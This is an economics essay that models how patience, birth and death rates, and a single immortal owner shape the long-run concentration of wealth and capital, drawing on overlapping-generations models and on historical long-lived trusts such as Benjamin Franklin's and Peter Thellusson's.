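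Between countries, an increase of one standard deviation in average patience was associated with an income more than five times as high. Measurement errors explain part of the contrast with individuals, since they largely average out across a country. Sunde and colleagues also used an overlapping-generations model to show that patience can have a larger effect on a country than on a person. If everyone saves and studies more, capital and skills make each other more productive. In the model, the resulting changes in wages and returns roughly doubled the effect of patience. Allowing educated people to raise everyone's productivity brought the effect close to the difference between countries. But the data are correlations, and living in a rich country might make people more patient.

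### From one lifetime to many generations

The Danish study can't show whether patient families keep getting richer relative to others over the centuries. In all the economies with mortal savers described so far, patient people are richer by retirement than impatient people of the same age and earnings, whether their estates go to patient heirs, random heirs or an insurance company. A comparison within one generation therefore can't show which of these economies is closest to the real one.

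Controlling for parental wealth makes this even harder. If patient parents leave more money and also pass on their patience, part of the advantage of having rich parents comes from the patience of earlier generations. Epper and colleagues were right to remove that part because they wanted to isolate each person's own saving, but it is the part that could grow over a lineage's successive generations.

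In the version of Hendricks's model with deliberate bequests, differences in patience add more to the richest 1 percent's share of wealth when more children inherit their parents' patience. They add 8 percentage points when no children do, 13 when half do, and 29 when 90 percent do.

He then compared the wealth of parents and children. In American data, a child's wealth is on average 4 to 5 percent higher if the parent's wealth is 10 percent higher. At a fraction of 0.9, the model produced about 6 percent or more, whichever assumption he made about estates. At 0.5 it produced between 4.5 and 5.6 percent. With deliberate bequests, even zero gave 4.1 percent, because inheriting wealth is enough to make the children of rich parents rich. The evidence therefore counts against very strong inheritance of patience, but it can't distinguish moderate inheritance from none. In the earlier table of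 heirs, the patient type's share of wealth differed only moderately between those two cases.

This comparison covers only the step from parent to child and describes typical families. An unusual family could choose heirs or tie up its money differently. If one family in 100,000 had stayed patient for ten generations, a sample of 3,620 people would almost certainly include no one from such a family.

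A small wealth gap within one lifetime can also become large over many generations. If two lineages kept discount rates that differed by 0.2 percentage points, the more patient one's wealth would grow by about 35 percent relative to the other's over 150 years, and more than sevenfold over 1,000.

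## An economy where nobody dies but newcomers keep arriving

In the Blanchard–Yaari economy, a newcomer replaces each person who dies, so either deaths or arrivals could limit patient people's share of consumption. To separate the two, suppose that nobody dies and the population grows by 1 percent a year. Patient people's share then stays at about 63 percent. A patient owner who was present at the start gets richer forever, but her share of the economy's wealth halves about every 135 years. If instead people die and nobody arrives, patient people's share of consumption rises to 100 percent. So when annuities are fair, the limit comes from arrivals.

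### New families that live for ever

Weil (1989), in *Overlapping Families of Infinitely-Lived Agents*, built a model in which everyone lives for ever, but new families keep entering the economy and receive nothing from existing ones. Weil showed that living for ever does not by itself allow a single representative agent to stand for the whole economy, as economists had widely assumed it did. His economy has most of the properties of ordinary overlapping-generations models. Markets can produce an inefficient result, and people may pay for a worthless asset because they expect to sell it to someone else later. It also generally matters whether the government taxes people now or borrows and taxes them later.

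Government debt is a useful test of whether births or deaths matter. Suppose the government borrows £100 per person, hands it out, and then taxes everyone equally for ever to pay the interest. If the people who received the money will also pay all the tax, they are no richer and have no reason to spend more. Economists call this debt neutrality. But if the interest rate is 1.49 percent and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the original recipients will pay only about £60 of each £100 in present value, and people who arrive later will pay the other £40.

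Blanchard had found that a risk of death breaks debt neutrality in an economy with a constant population, and Weil had found that population growth breaks it even if nobody dies. Buiter (1986), in *Death, Population Growth, Productivity Growth and Debt Neutrality*, combined both in one model and proved that debt is neutral only if the birth rate, which is the sum of the death rate and the population growth rate, is zero. Leaving aside productivity growth, the future resources of people now alive shrink at the death rate p, while the government's tax base grows at the population growth rate n. The difference, n + p, comes from people not yet born.

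Blanchard's result therefore depended on births as well as deaths, since a constant population needs one birth for every death. In another paper on debt neutrality, Buiter concluded that uncertain lifetimes are neither necessary nor sufficient to break it. A positive birth rate is sufficient, unless parents and children give each other money. (Debt also stops being neutral if some people have a higher risk of death than others.)

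### How the birth rate limits a type's wealth

Buiter's result is about taxes, but the same sum determines how rich a type can become. Write X again for the average total wealth of a type's members, and let the type make up a constant fraction of newcomers. Blanchard's birth and death rates were equal. With separate rates, b and p, and fair annuities as before, the type's combined wealth changes each year, per member, by

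(r − ρ − p)X + bh

The number of members also changes, by b − p. Subtracting (b − p)X gives the change in average wealth:

(r − ρ − b)X + bh

The death rate has cancelled out. It slows the growth of the type's combined wealth, but it slows the growth of its membership by just as much. Average wealth settles at

X = b·h/(b + ρ − r)

as long as r − ρ is below b. If productivity grows at a rate g, each new cohort arrives with more human wealth than the last, so average wealth can grow at g without pulling away from what newcomers bring. The condition then becomes

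r − ρ < b + g

Buiter assumed the same condition for his single type, with the birth rate written as n + p.

In the two-type economy with free borrowing, if nobody dies and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the interest rate settles at 1.49 percent. Average total wealth is then 1.94 times a newcomer's among the patient and 0.28 times a newcomer's among the impatient. The impatient spend their wealth four times as fast, which leaves the patient with 63 percent of consumption.

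Other combinations of births and deaths separate the two effects further.

| Death rate | Population growth | Birth rate | Interest rate | Patient type's share of total wealth | Patient type's share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2% | 0% | tends to 1% | tends to 100% | tends to 100% |
| 2% | −1% | 1% | 1.56% | 89% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 1.52% | 88% | 74% |
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1.49% | 87% | 63% |
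| 2% | 0% | 2% | 2.03% | 80% | 67% |
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 1.88% | 79% | 48% |

The patient type's share of total wealth depends almost entirely on the birth rate. It is 87 to 89 percent when the birth rate is 1 percent and about 80 percent when it is 2 percent, whatever the death rate. In the first row, the death rate is as high as anywhere in the table, but nobody arrives with unspent wages, so the patient type takes over as it would if nobody died.

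Deaths do raise the patient type's share of consumption. A 2 percent risk of death makes patient people spend their wealth half as fast as impatient people, instead of a quarter as fast, which brings their type's share of consumption closer to its share of wealth.

The last row is an example of the inefficiency that Weil described. Keeping capital per person constant there requires adding 2 percent to the capital stock every year, but capital earns only 1.88 percent. People as a group put more into capital than they get out of it, and they could all consume more if they held less.

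Population growth alone is therefore a poor guide to how strong the limit is. If the population in the third row started to grow by 1 percent a year because people stopped dying, the patient type's share of total wealth would barely change. If it grew because the birth rate doubled, that share would fall from 88 to 80 percent. Mierau and Turnovsky, in *Fertility and mortality in a neoclassical growth model*, also found in their simulations that the economic effects of faster population growth depend greatly on whether more births or fewer deaths cause it.

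### A founder's shrinking share

At an interest rate of 1.49 percent, the total wealth of a patient owner who has been in this economy from the beginning grows by 0.49 percent a year and doubles about every 143 years. The economy's total wealth grows as fast as the population, by 1 percent a year, and doubles about every 70 years. Her share therefore shrinks by about 0.51 percent a year and halves every 135 years. If she had a tenth of all wealth at the start, she would be about 130 times richer after 1,000 years, but her share would have fallen to about 0.06 percent.

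Nobody overtakes the founder. Every patient newcomer saves in the same way and starts with the same human wealth, so she stays ahead of each of them by a constant ratio. Her share of wealth shrinks only because their number keeps growing. Patient people together still own 87 percent of the wealth.

The founder's share shrinks towards zero because some newcomers are as patient as she is. If every newcomer were impatient, her wealth would outgrow the economy until her saving had pushed the interest rate down to 2 percent. At that rate her wealth would grow by 1 percent a year, as fast as the population. She would then own about 71 percent of all wealth and get 38 percent of consumption for ever.

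The speed of dilution depends mainly on the birth rate. The founder's share would halve every 62 years with population growth of 2 percent, but only about every 1,500 years with growth of 0.1 percent. Productivity growth makes little difference, even though it appears in the condition above. If productivity grew by 2 percent a year, newcomers would arrive with higher and higher wages, but the interest rate would rise to about 3.5 percent, so the founder's wealth would grow faster too. Her share would halve every 131 years instead of every 135.

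### Which types can own capital

With unrestricted borrowing, the average impatient person in the immortal economy owes 48 years' wages, and the patient type holds assets worth four times the capital stock. So although arrivals limit the patient type's share of consumption, they don't spread the ownership of capital to everyone. Bouché and Pakhnin studied in 2025 whether arrivals spread it at all.

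Bouché and Pakhnin modelled an economy in which agents live forever and existing agents ignore the interests of newcomers. They assumed that capital and labour are substitutes in production and that utility is isoelastic (log utility is one example). Under these assumptions, they proved that the economy has exactly one steady state in per-capita terms, in which either the most patient agents own all the capital or some less patient agents also own part of it.

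If utility is logarithmic, the wage is constant and nobody can borrow, a newcomer with no assets saves only if the interest rate is above her discount rate. This condition separates the two forms. In Becker's economy the interest rate equals the lowest discount rate, so nobody less patient has a reason to save. But when patient people keep arriving with nothing, the interest rate must be somewhat higher than that, or they would never build up any assets.

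Let ρ₁ be the lowest discount rate and ρ₂ the next lowest. Suppose first that only the most patient type saves, and call the interest rate at which it would hold the whole capital stock r*. If ρ₂ is at or above r*, the second type doesn't want to save at that rate, so the most patient own everything. If ρ₂ is below r*, the second type saves too and owns some of the capital. The formula for X also puts a ceiling on r*, because the most patient type's wealth would grow without limit if r* reached ρ₁ + b. So less patient people own capital only if

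ρ₂ < r*, where r* is between ρ₁ and ρ₁ + b

In an economy where nobody dies, with 1 percent population growth and half of the people having a discount rate of 1 percent, r* is 1.16 percent. People with a discount rate of 4 percent own no capital. If their rate were 1.1 percent instead, they would own about 18 percent of the capital. In Becker's economy, even that small difference in discount rates would leave them with none.

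The rarer the most patient people are, the higher r* is, because fewer savers have to supply the same capital. If they made up a tenth of the population, r* would be 1.54 percent, and however rare they were, it would stay below 2 percent. A type whose discount rate exceeds the lowest by more than the birth rate therefore never owns capital, whatever the mix of types. Productivity growth doesn't change this, because it raises the interest rate but people who expect their wages to rise also need a higher rate before they will save.

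Owning all the capital raises consumption only slightly in this economy. With discount rates of 1 and 4 percent, the patient half of the population owns the whole capital stock but gets only 51 percent of consumption. Capital earns 1.16 percent a year, and its owners must reinvest 1 percentage point of that to keep up with population growth.

#### Debt, taxes and subsidies

Bouché and Pakhnin showed that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can each move the economy from the first form to the second. In the simple version with no borrowing, all three do this by raising r*.

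- Public debt gives savers government bonds to hold as well as the capital stock, and they hold more only at a higher interest rate. Debt equal to a year's output would raise r* from 1.16 to 1.19 percent.
- A labour income tax leaves newcomers with less to save from, which makes capital scarcer. A 30 percent tax, spent on public services, would raise r* to 1.22 percent.
- A capital subsidy increases the return that savers receive. A subsidy of 1 percentage point, paid for by taxing wages, would raise r* to 1.20 percent.

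The effects also depend on newcomers arriving. Without them, the most patient household would hold any amount of government debt at an interest rate equal to its own discount rate, and nobody else would start to save.

These changes are small for such large policies, at least in this example. They would lead people with a discount rate of 1.18 percent to hold capital, for instance, but not people with a rate of 1.5 percent. None of these policies could raise r* to 2 percent, because its ceiling depends only on the lowest discount rate and the birth rate. Arrivals therefore spread capital among people who are almost equally patient, and the rest live on their wages.

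### What makes someone a newcomer

New people dilute existing owners only if they have something to earn, they own what they earn, and no existing owner provides for them.

The first condition fails if someone else owns the newcomers' earnings, as slaveholders did. An owner who will receive the wages of future workers can count the present value of those wages as part of her wealth today. If new workers are divided among owners in proportion to wealth, the growth rate of every owner's wealth rises by the same amount. The wealth of patient owners then outgrows that of impatient owners just as it would if nobody had arrived. The same would be true if all the earnings of an AI system's copies went to the owner of the original.

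If newcomers can't earn anything from their labour, h is zero and they add nothing to any type's wealth. Average wealth falls as the population grows, but existing owners still hold everything, and the most patient type's share tends to 100 percent. In cases between this one and the economy above, the limit weakens as wages become a smaller part of income. The figures below again assume immortal people, free borrowing and population growth of 1 percent.

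| Capital share of income before depreciation | Patient type's share of consumption | Time for a founder's share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 63% | 135 years |
| Two-thirds | 69% | 186 years |
| Nine-tenths | 84% | about 450 years |

A founder's share still shrinks when workers get only a tenth of income, but more than three times as slowly.

The third condition fails when new people are born into families that plan for them, as in Barro's model. Groth (2015) explains in *The Basic Representative Agent Model* that a birth in the standard growth model only enlarges an existing family. The family's wealth already includes the child's wages, and the family has already set aside consumption for the child. Each member's share of the economy may fall as the population grows, but births don't reduce the family's share if it has as many children as other families.

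An owner who never dies will not necessarily provide for newcomers. Buiter pointed out that living forever does not make consumers care about later generations or give them the means to transfer resources to those generations.

Many real births fall between these cases, because parents leave their children something but not enough to make them part of a single family plan. The 2 percent a year that Gârleanu and Panageas used for the United States counts every birth and every immigrant as a full newcomer. Since some of those children inherit large sums, newcomers must dilute founders' shares by less than 2 percent a year.

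## One immortal owner among mortals

Suppose one owner in the Blanchard–Yaari economy never dies, while everyone else faces a 2 percent risk of death each year. If the owner's discount rate is 1 percent, the same as a patient mortal's, the owner eventually holds all the capital and has lent mortals more than the capital is worth. But it gets only about 17 percent of consumption, because wages still go to mortals. If its discount rate is 2.5 percent, its share of the economy shrinks to nothing, though either process takes centuries.

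The owner in this section is the only immortal. The founder in the last section also lived for ever, but newcomers who were just as patient and long-lived kept diluting her share. The immortal owner here has assets but no wages, and it is a price-taker, meaning it treats wages and the interest rate as given even when it is large enough to change them.

### A test for survival

With log utility, the owner's assets grow at r − ρ. The economy grows at n + g, where n is population growth and g is productivity growth. The owner's share of the economy therefore grows at

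r − ρ − n − g

While the owner is small, its saving hardly affects the interest rate. The rate is then the one that mortals would produce on their own, r*. (In the last section, r* was the rate at which the most patient type alone would hold the whole capital stock. Here all the mortals hold it together.) The owner's share shrinks towards zero if

r* < ρ + n + g

If r* is higher than that sum, the share grows. But the owner's saving makes capital more plentiful and loans cheaper, so the interest rate falls until it equals ρ + n + g. The owner's share then stops growing. At that interest rate mortals want to hold a certain amount of assets, and the owner holds the rest:

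owner's assets = capital stock + government debt − mortals' assets

If mortals owe more than they own, the last term adds to the owner's assets instead of reducing them.

Being more patient than everyone else is neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. In the two-type economy with a 2 percent death rate and no growth, r* is 2.03 percent. An owner with a discount rate of 1.5 percent survives, even though half of the mortals are more patient, with a rate of 1 percent. An owner with a rate of 2.5 percent does not survive, even though it spends a smaller fraction of its wealth each year than any mortal does (even patient mortals spend 3 percent). Mortals as a group keep adding new savings from their wages, while the owner has only the return on its existing wealth.

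The highest discount rate at which an immortal owner survives depends on how fast the mortals die and how fast their number grows. These figures are for the two-type economy with free borrowing and no productivity growth.

| Mortals' death rate | Population growth | r* | Immortal owner survives if its discount rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2.03% | 2.03% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
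| 0.1% | 0% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.96% | 0.96% |
| 0% | 2% | 1.88% | no positive rate |

Longer lives for everyone else make survival harder for the immortal owner. Mortals who expect to live for 1,000 years save almost as much as an immortal would, so the immortal gains little advantage over them by saving.

Population growth makes survival even harder. With a birth rate of 2 percent, r* is close to 2 percent whether the newborns replace people who have died or add to the population. But if they add to it, the owner also has to keep up with a growing economy. When nobody dies and the population grows by 2 percent a year, even an owner that spent nothing would fall behind, because capital earns only 1.88 percent.

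Productivity growth makes little difference. If productivity grew by 2 percent a year in the economy with a 2 percent death rate, r* would rise to about 3.97 percent, and the discount rate below which the owner survives would fall from 2.03 to 1.97 percent.

### How much the owner ends up with

Take the owner with a discount rate of 1 percent in the two-type economy, where neither the population nor productivity grows. It keeps accumulating until the interest rate has fallen from 2.03 to 1 percent. Human wealth, w/(r + p), is then 33.3 years' wages for every mortal. The formula for a type's average total wealth, X = p·h/(p + ρ − r), gives

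patient mortals: X = 0.02 × 33.3/0.02 = 33.3 years' wages

impatient mortals: X = 0.02 × 33.3/0.05 = 13.3 years' wages

Patient mortals therefore have only human wealth. Because the interest rate equals their discount rate, they gain nothing by postponing consumption, so they spend exactly their wages. Impatient mortals owe 20 years' wages each on average, or 10 years' wages per head of the whole population. The capital stock is worth 8.3 years' wages per head. Only the immortal is left to own the capital and lend to the impatient mortals, so it holds 18.3 years' wages per head, about 2.2 times the capital stock.

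At 1 percent interest, these assets earn income equal to 18.3 percent of total wages each year, and the owner spends all of it. Total consumption is wages plus the return on capital, or 108.3 percent of wages, so the owner's share of consumption is about 17 percent. Patient mortals get 46 percent, down from 67 percent before the immortal arrived. The impatient get 37 percent, up from 33, because they can now borrow more cheaply.

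The immortal has displaced patient mortals as the owner of capital despite being no more patient than they are. While a patient mortal survives, their wealth grows at the same percentage rate as the immortal's. But patient mortals as a group spend 3 percent of their wealth each year, while the immortal spends only 1 percent.

A different discount rate would lead to a different outcome.

| Immortal owner's discount rate | Final interest rate | Its assets, as a multiple of the capital stock | Its share of consumption |
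|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.03% | 0 | 0% |
| 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.1 | 2% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4 | 15% |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.8 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.4 | 3% |

A more patient owner accumulates more wealth, but its share of consumption peaks at about 17 percent, when its discount rate is 1.1 percent. An owner more patient than that pushes the interest rate so low that its larger fortune earns less.

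That peak also limits an owner that isn't a price-taker. Such an owner would account for the fact that its own saving lowers the interest rate, so it would stop accumulating sooner. An owner that keeps its assets constant can spend only the interest on them, and that interest is at most about 17 percent of this economy's consumption, however much it owns.

Much of the owner's income comes from lending on a scale that no real lender would risk, with the average impatient person owing 20 years' pay. If nobody could borrow, r* would be 1.7 percent and an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent would still take over the whole capital stock. The owner would then get 7.7 percent of consumption, which is all the income from capital left after replacing worn-out machines and buildings.

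### How long it takes

The interest rate starts at r* and falls as the owner becomes large. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the owner's assets therefore never grow faster than about 1.03 percent a year. To multiply its share of the capital stock by 1,000, the owner needs at least

log(1,000)/0.0103 = 670 years

An owner that started with a ten-thousandth of the capital stock would need all of that time to own a tenth. Starting with a millionth, it would need about 1,100 years. At a tenth, it would still be far from its final position, and its progress would slow as the interest rate neared 1 percent.

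Greater patience would help only moderately. An owner with a discount rate of 0.5 percent would need at least 450 years to increase its share a thousandfold, and one that reinvested everything would still need 340. The same increase would take about 1,300 years at 1.5 percent and about 20,000 at 2 percent. Decline is also slow, since the owner with a rate of 2.5 percent loses half its share about every 150 years.

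If mortals lived for 1,000 years on average, r* would be so close to 1 percent that an owner with a 1 percent discount rate would need about 13,000 years to grow a thousandfold. If r* instead exceeded ρ + n + g by 3 percentage points, the same growth would take about 230 years. The timescale therefore depends much more on the gap between r* and ρ + n + g than on immortality.

Regular losses narrow the gap. An annual tax or fee of 1.03 percent of assets would be enough to stop an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent from ever growing richer. If a rare disaster had a 0.5 percent chance each year of wiping out everything the owner had, the owner would have only about a 3.5 percent chance of lasting 670 years.

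#### Whether there is only one path

The test assumes that mortals alone would produce a single interest rate. Farmer and Zabczyk's economy with 62 generations has several steady states. In such an economy, an immortal owner's wealth might grow or shrink depending on the starting point.

Even near a given steady state, expectations may affect what happens. Muller and Woodford (1988), in *Determinacy of equilibrium in stationary economies with both finite and infinite lived consumers*, studied economies that contain both mortals and immortals. In the set-up described in Muller's *Determinacy of Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Economics* (1983), each generation of mortals lives for two periods, while a fixed group of immortals is present in every period. People can own land, which yields the same goods for ever. Muller and Woodford asked whether only one future path of prices is possible when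 everyone foresees prices correctly.

Muller and Woodford found that prices near a steady state can follow many possible paths, and that this doesn't require unusual parameter values. They also identified extreme cases in which the path is unique. An immortal owner therefore doesn't guarantee a predictable economy, even though it plans for every future date. Because the result concerns paths near a steady state, it limits what the test can predict about the next few decades more than what it implies about the immortal owner's final share.

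In *Determinacy of Equilibrium in an Overlapping Generations Model with Heterogenous Agents*, Nourry and Venditti examined the same question for an economy in which only some people care about their descendants. If those people leave bequests in the steady state, standard assumptions about preferences and technology rule out multiple nearby equilibrium paths, however small their share of the population.

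### Families that leave bequests and families that don't

A family whose members provide for all their descendants can save like an immortal owner. Economists have therefore studied economies with both immortal and mortal owners mainly as a mix of altruists, who care about their children's well-being and leave them bequests, and non-altruists, who save only for themselves.

Michel and Pestieau (1998), in *Fiscal Policy in a Growth Model with Both Altruistic and Nonaltruistic Agents*, put altruists and non-altruists into an overlapping-generations model. Their follow-up paper summarised the main result, that the altruists' discount rate alone determines the economy's long-run capital stock. A larger proportion of non-altruists doesn't change the capital stock, and so doesn't change wages, but it makes people better off in the steady state because the same inheritance is divided among fewer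 altruists.

In the follow-up, *Fiscal policy when individuals differ regarding to altruism and labor supply*, Michel and Pestieau (1998) let people choose how much to work. If there are few enough altruists, each becomes so rich that they all stop working and live on what they inherited. Only non-altruists then earn wages. The altruists resemble the immortal owner in the example, which has no wages.

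Neither version establishes that altruists must leave bequests. That is where the survival test comes in, and Michel and Pestieau (2002), in *Fiscal policy with agents differing in altruism and in ability*, proved a version of it. People in this model work in one period, retire in the next and have children exactly as altruistic as themselves. Families differ in altruism and in how productive they are. In the steady state only the most altruistic families can leave bequests, and they do so if

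capital stock at which the interest rate satisfies them > what everyone would save for retirement at that interest rate

Ignoring compounding, the interest rate that satisfies the most altruistic families is their discount rate plus population growth, the same sum as in the test for an immortal owner. If retirement saving already supplies enough capital to bring the interest rate down to that level, even these families leave no bequests, and everyone behaves like the savers in Diamond's economy.

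The two-period economy described earlier passes this test easily. With only mortals, its interest rate is 3.1 percent, and a family or immortal owner with a discount rate of 1 percent would push it down to 1 percent. The capital stock would then be worth about 1.44 times a generation's wages, but people saving for retirement would supply only 0.33 times those wages. The family or immortal owner would hold the remaining 77 percent of the capital.

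The immortal owner would never get the other 23 percent of wealth. In Michel and Pestieau's economy, the most altruistic families own all the inherited wealth, but the other families own what they have saved for old age. Michel and Pestieau therefore overstate the concentration when they describe the most altruistic families as owning all wealth. In the Blanchard–Yaari economy nobody retires, so the immortal can end up with everything.

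The owner would get about 26 percent of consumption in the two-period economy, even though it would hold a smaller share of the capital than in the Blanchard–Yaari example. Capital in the two-period economy never wears out, so its owners can consume a third of output. In the Blanchard–Yaari example, replacing worn-out capital takes five-sixths of the gross return when the interest rate is 1 percent.

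#### Who sets the interest rate

Michel and Pestieau found that the long-run interest rate depends only on the most altruistic type, regardless of how many people belong to it or how productive they are. As that type becomes rarer, the wealth of each member grows without limit. A very small group, or one owner, can therefore determine the return on capital for everybody after accumulating for long enough.

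The most altruistic families set the interest rate, but they do not always have the highest standard of living. If they are numerous and earn little, a highly productive family that inherits nothing can consume more than they do.

Government debt shifts income towards whoever sets the interest rate. The most altruistic families buy the extra bonds, and the interest rate and capital stock do not change. Everyone pays taxes to cover the interest, but in the end these families receive it. In the example with the immortal owner and free borrowing, government debt equal to a year's output would raise the owner's share of consumption from 17 to about 18 percent if workers paid the interest.

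State pensions funded by current workers' contributions have a similar effect if everyone earns the same. But if earnings are unequal and the pension is flat, people on low wages can gain at the expense of higher earners and sometimes of the altruists.

#### Savers and spenders

Mankiw (2000), in *The Savers-Spenders Theory of Fiscal Policy*, simplified the economy further, to two groups. Savers plan for themselves and all their descendants, as if they were immortal. Spenders consume their whole after-tax wage in every period. Savers therefore own all the capital, and the long-run return on it equals their discount rate.

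Mankiw and John Campbell had estimated that about half of income goes to people who spend all their current income. Mankiw also cited Edward Wolff's finding that the poorest two-fifths of American households held 0.2 percent of the country's wealth, while the richest 5 percent held 60 percent. These figures support the idea that many people barely save, but they are weaker evidence that the rich plan for all their descendants, because people can also become rich through luck, high pay or saving for retirement.

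In the two-type economy without borrowing, mortals all plan ahead but end up behaving like spenders. Once the immortal has pushed the interest rate down to 1 percent, even patient mortals have no reason to save, so all mortals spend exactly their wages.

Mankiw then concluded that spenders would not tax capital at all if they were in the majority and cared only about their own after-tax wages in the steady state. Savers supply capital until its after-tax return equals their discount rate, so a tax reduces the capital stock until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less capital to work with and earn lower wages.

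However, the loss to workers can be very small. Suppose the immortal in the two-type economy without borrowing has a discount rate of 1 percent, and the government taxes the return on capital at 20 percent and gives the revenue to workers. The return before tax rises from 1 to 1.25 percent and wages fall by 2 percent, but the revenue makes up for nearly all of the lost wages, leaving workers 0.06 percent worse off. A tax of 50 percent would leave them 0.8 percent worse off.

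The argument is weaker still if mortals can save. If only the immortal paid the tax, a rate above about 42 percent would raise the pre-tax return the immortal requires above 1.7 percent. Mortals would hold the whole capital stock at a return of 1.7 percent, so the immortal's share would shrink to zero. Wages would be 5 to 6 percent lower than with the immortal and no tax, but a higher tax rate wouldn't lower them further. Mankiw's spenders couldn't replace the immortal's capital, because they never save.

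Mankiw's result also compares steady states, which a saver that accumulates at 1 percent a year may take centuries to reach. He acknowledged that in the short run, spenders would be tempted to confiscate all the capital and consume it.

### Is owning all the capital dominance?

A critic could argue that whoever owns every machine and building dominates the economy, even with only 17 percent of consumption. The owner consumes little because it is patient, and it could spend far more for several decades. It holds 44 percent of total wealth, even when the total includes the mortals' human wealth. Ownership also lets it decide what to build, whom to employ and which political causes to fund, and its share of consumption doesn't measure that power.

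The critic is right that a share of consumption is a poor measure of control. It is a better measure of what the owner leaves for other people. Wages in the final steady state are about 8 percent higher than they would be without the immortal, because there is more capital to work with. Cheaper borrowing also helps newcomers to spend their wages when they want to. Compared with newcomers in the economy without the immortal, patient ones are as well off as if they consumed about 3 percent more throughout their lives, and impatient ones more than 20 percent more. (People who saved before the interest rate fell could lose from the change.)

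These gains depend on competition. In all of these models, firms pay workers what they add to output, because a worker who got less could move to another firm. If one owner controlled every firm, it could pay workers less because they would have nowhere else to go. The 17 percent ceiling would not apply in that case, since it covers only an owner that influences the interest rate through its saving.

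Mortals could respond by saving and setting up their own firms. In the example with free borrowing, they would hold the whole capital stock if it earned 2.03 percent, so the owner could not keep the return above that level forever. But newcomers start with nothing, and building a rival capital stock would take them decades. The owner could also perhaps buy their firms or get laws passed against them.

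The owner also depends on the law. Its loans have value only if courts make mortals repay them, and it keeps its capital only if governments resist the temptation that Mankiw described. Over the 670 years or more that it needs to grow a thousandfold, mortals will have many opportunities to tax it, default on their debts or confiscate what it owns.

The disagreement is mostly about whether owning capital gives the owner power over wages and laws. If it doesn't, mortals can live well in an economy whose capital they don't own, and the owner depends on their continued consent. If it does, the owner's 17 percent share of consumption is not stable, because the owner could use that power to take more. Even without such power, the owner's share would rise if wages became a smaller part of income.

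## Trusts and endowments built to last for centuries

Trusts and endowments aren't limited by a human lifespan, but the best-known attempts to let one compound for centuries fell far short of their founders' plans. Benjamin Franklin's two funds lasted 200 years and grew to about a quarter and a ninth of the size he had planned. Peter Thellusson's fortune hardly grew in 62 years. Courts stopped Jonathan Holdeen's trusts, some of which were meant to last 1,000 years, from reinvesting their income.

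In the two-type economy, the wealth of an immortal owner with a discount rate of 1 percent grows only about 1 percent a year faster than everyone else's, so a yearly risk of about 1 percent of losing everything would cancel the expected advantage. Old universities have faced a smaller risk, and many American states have removed or greatly extended the time limit on family trusts, so future trusts may do better than past ones.

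In a trust, trustees hold property for someone else's benefit and follow the donor's instructions. New trustees can replace old ones, so a trust can outlive everyone who set it up.

### Franklin's 200-year funds

Benjamin Franklin died in April 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. In his will, which ExplorePAHistory reproduces, he told Boston to lend the money at 5 percent to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship in the town. Philadelphia's fund worked in the same way. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* explains that Franklin expected each fund to grow to £131,000 after a century at 5 percent interest. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and let the other £31,000 grow for another hundred years to £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the 1790 exchange rate.

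In April 1990 Franklin's Boston fund held about $4.5 million (Woltman, 1990, *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*). The Boston and Philadelphia funds together held $6.5 million (Butterfield, 1990, *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*), which leaves about $2 million for Philadelphia.

Most of Philadelphia's shortfall arose in the first century. By 1907 its fund had grown by about 3.2 percent a year, to $172,350. At 5 percent it would have reached about $1.3 million. The city gave $133,076 of this to the Franklin Institute, a science museum, and the remaining $39,000 or so grew by nearly 5 percent a year until 1990.

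Franklin's loans were part of the problem. TIME's *Ben's Bad Calculation* blames borrowers who defaulted in the mid-nineteenth century, and Philanthropy Roundtable adds that the apprenticeship system disappeared. Boston took fewer risks with its money, while Philadelphia kept lending to individuals. Carosa (2017) reports in *The Tale of Two Trusts* that after a century Boston's fund was about three times as large as Philadelphia's. A Boston banker credited "keeping the politicians out".

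Even if everything had gone to plan, neither fund would have become large relative to the economy. Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) points out that a trust can grow enormous and still be small relative to the economy if its return is no higher than economic growth. On standard estimates, American output in current dollars rose about 30,000-fold between 1790 and 1990. Money invested at 5 percent over that period, with no withdrawals, would have grown about 17,000-fold.

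When the 200 years of Franklin's plan were up, people argued over who should get the money, and Boston's fund was still tied up in court in 1993. *Tips For Growing Your Dynastic Wealth* (2022) reprints a passage from Lapham's Quarterly in which Franklin admitted that he might have flattered himself "with a vain fancy" that his plan would run for so long without interruption.

### Thellusson's will

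Thellusson, a London merchant, died in July 1797 and left over £600,000 in money, plus land that brought in about £5,000 a year. He wanted most of this to accumulate until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild alive at his death had died. The descendants then living would divide the fortune. *Thellusson v Woodford*, an encyclopedia article on the case, gives an estimate of more than £14 million for the final sum, and *Tips For Growing Your Dynastic Wealth* gives £19 million. The lower figure implies growth of about 5 percent a year.

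The family challenged the will, but the courts upheld it. The will's trustees held land in Grenada and England until 1859, according to English Heritage. A lawsuit over who the heirs were began in 1856, and the House of Lords settled it in June 1859. *Thellusson v Woodford* reports that by then heavy expenses had left the heirs with little more than the original fortune. The Times told the story that year in *Winged Riches* as a warning against vanity.

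Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800, before it was known how Thellusson's fund would turn out. The Act generally stopped donors from having income reinvested for more than 21 years after their deaths. It didn't apply to Thellusson's will, so it didn't cause his fund to fail.

### Holdeen's trusts for Pennsylvania

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer and businessman, wanted governments to live on investments instead of taxes. Between 1936 and 1956 he made about 186 trust agreements with his children and friends, according to the United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975). The trusts were to last for 500 or 1,000 years and then pay everything to the state of Pennsylvania.

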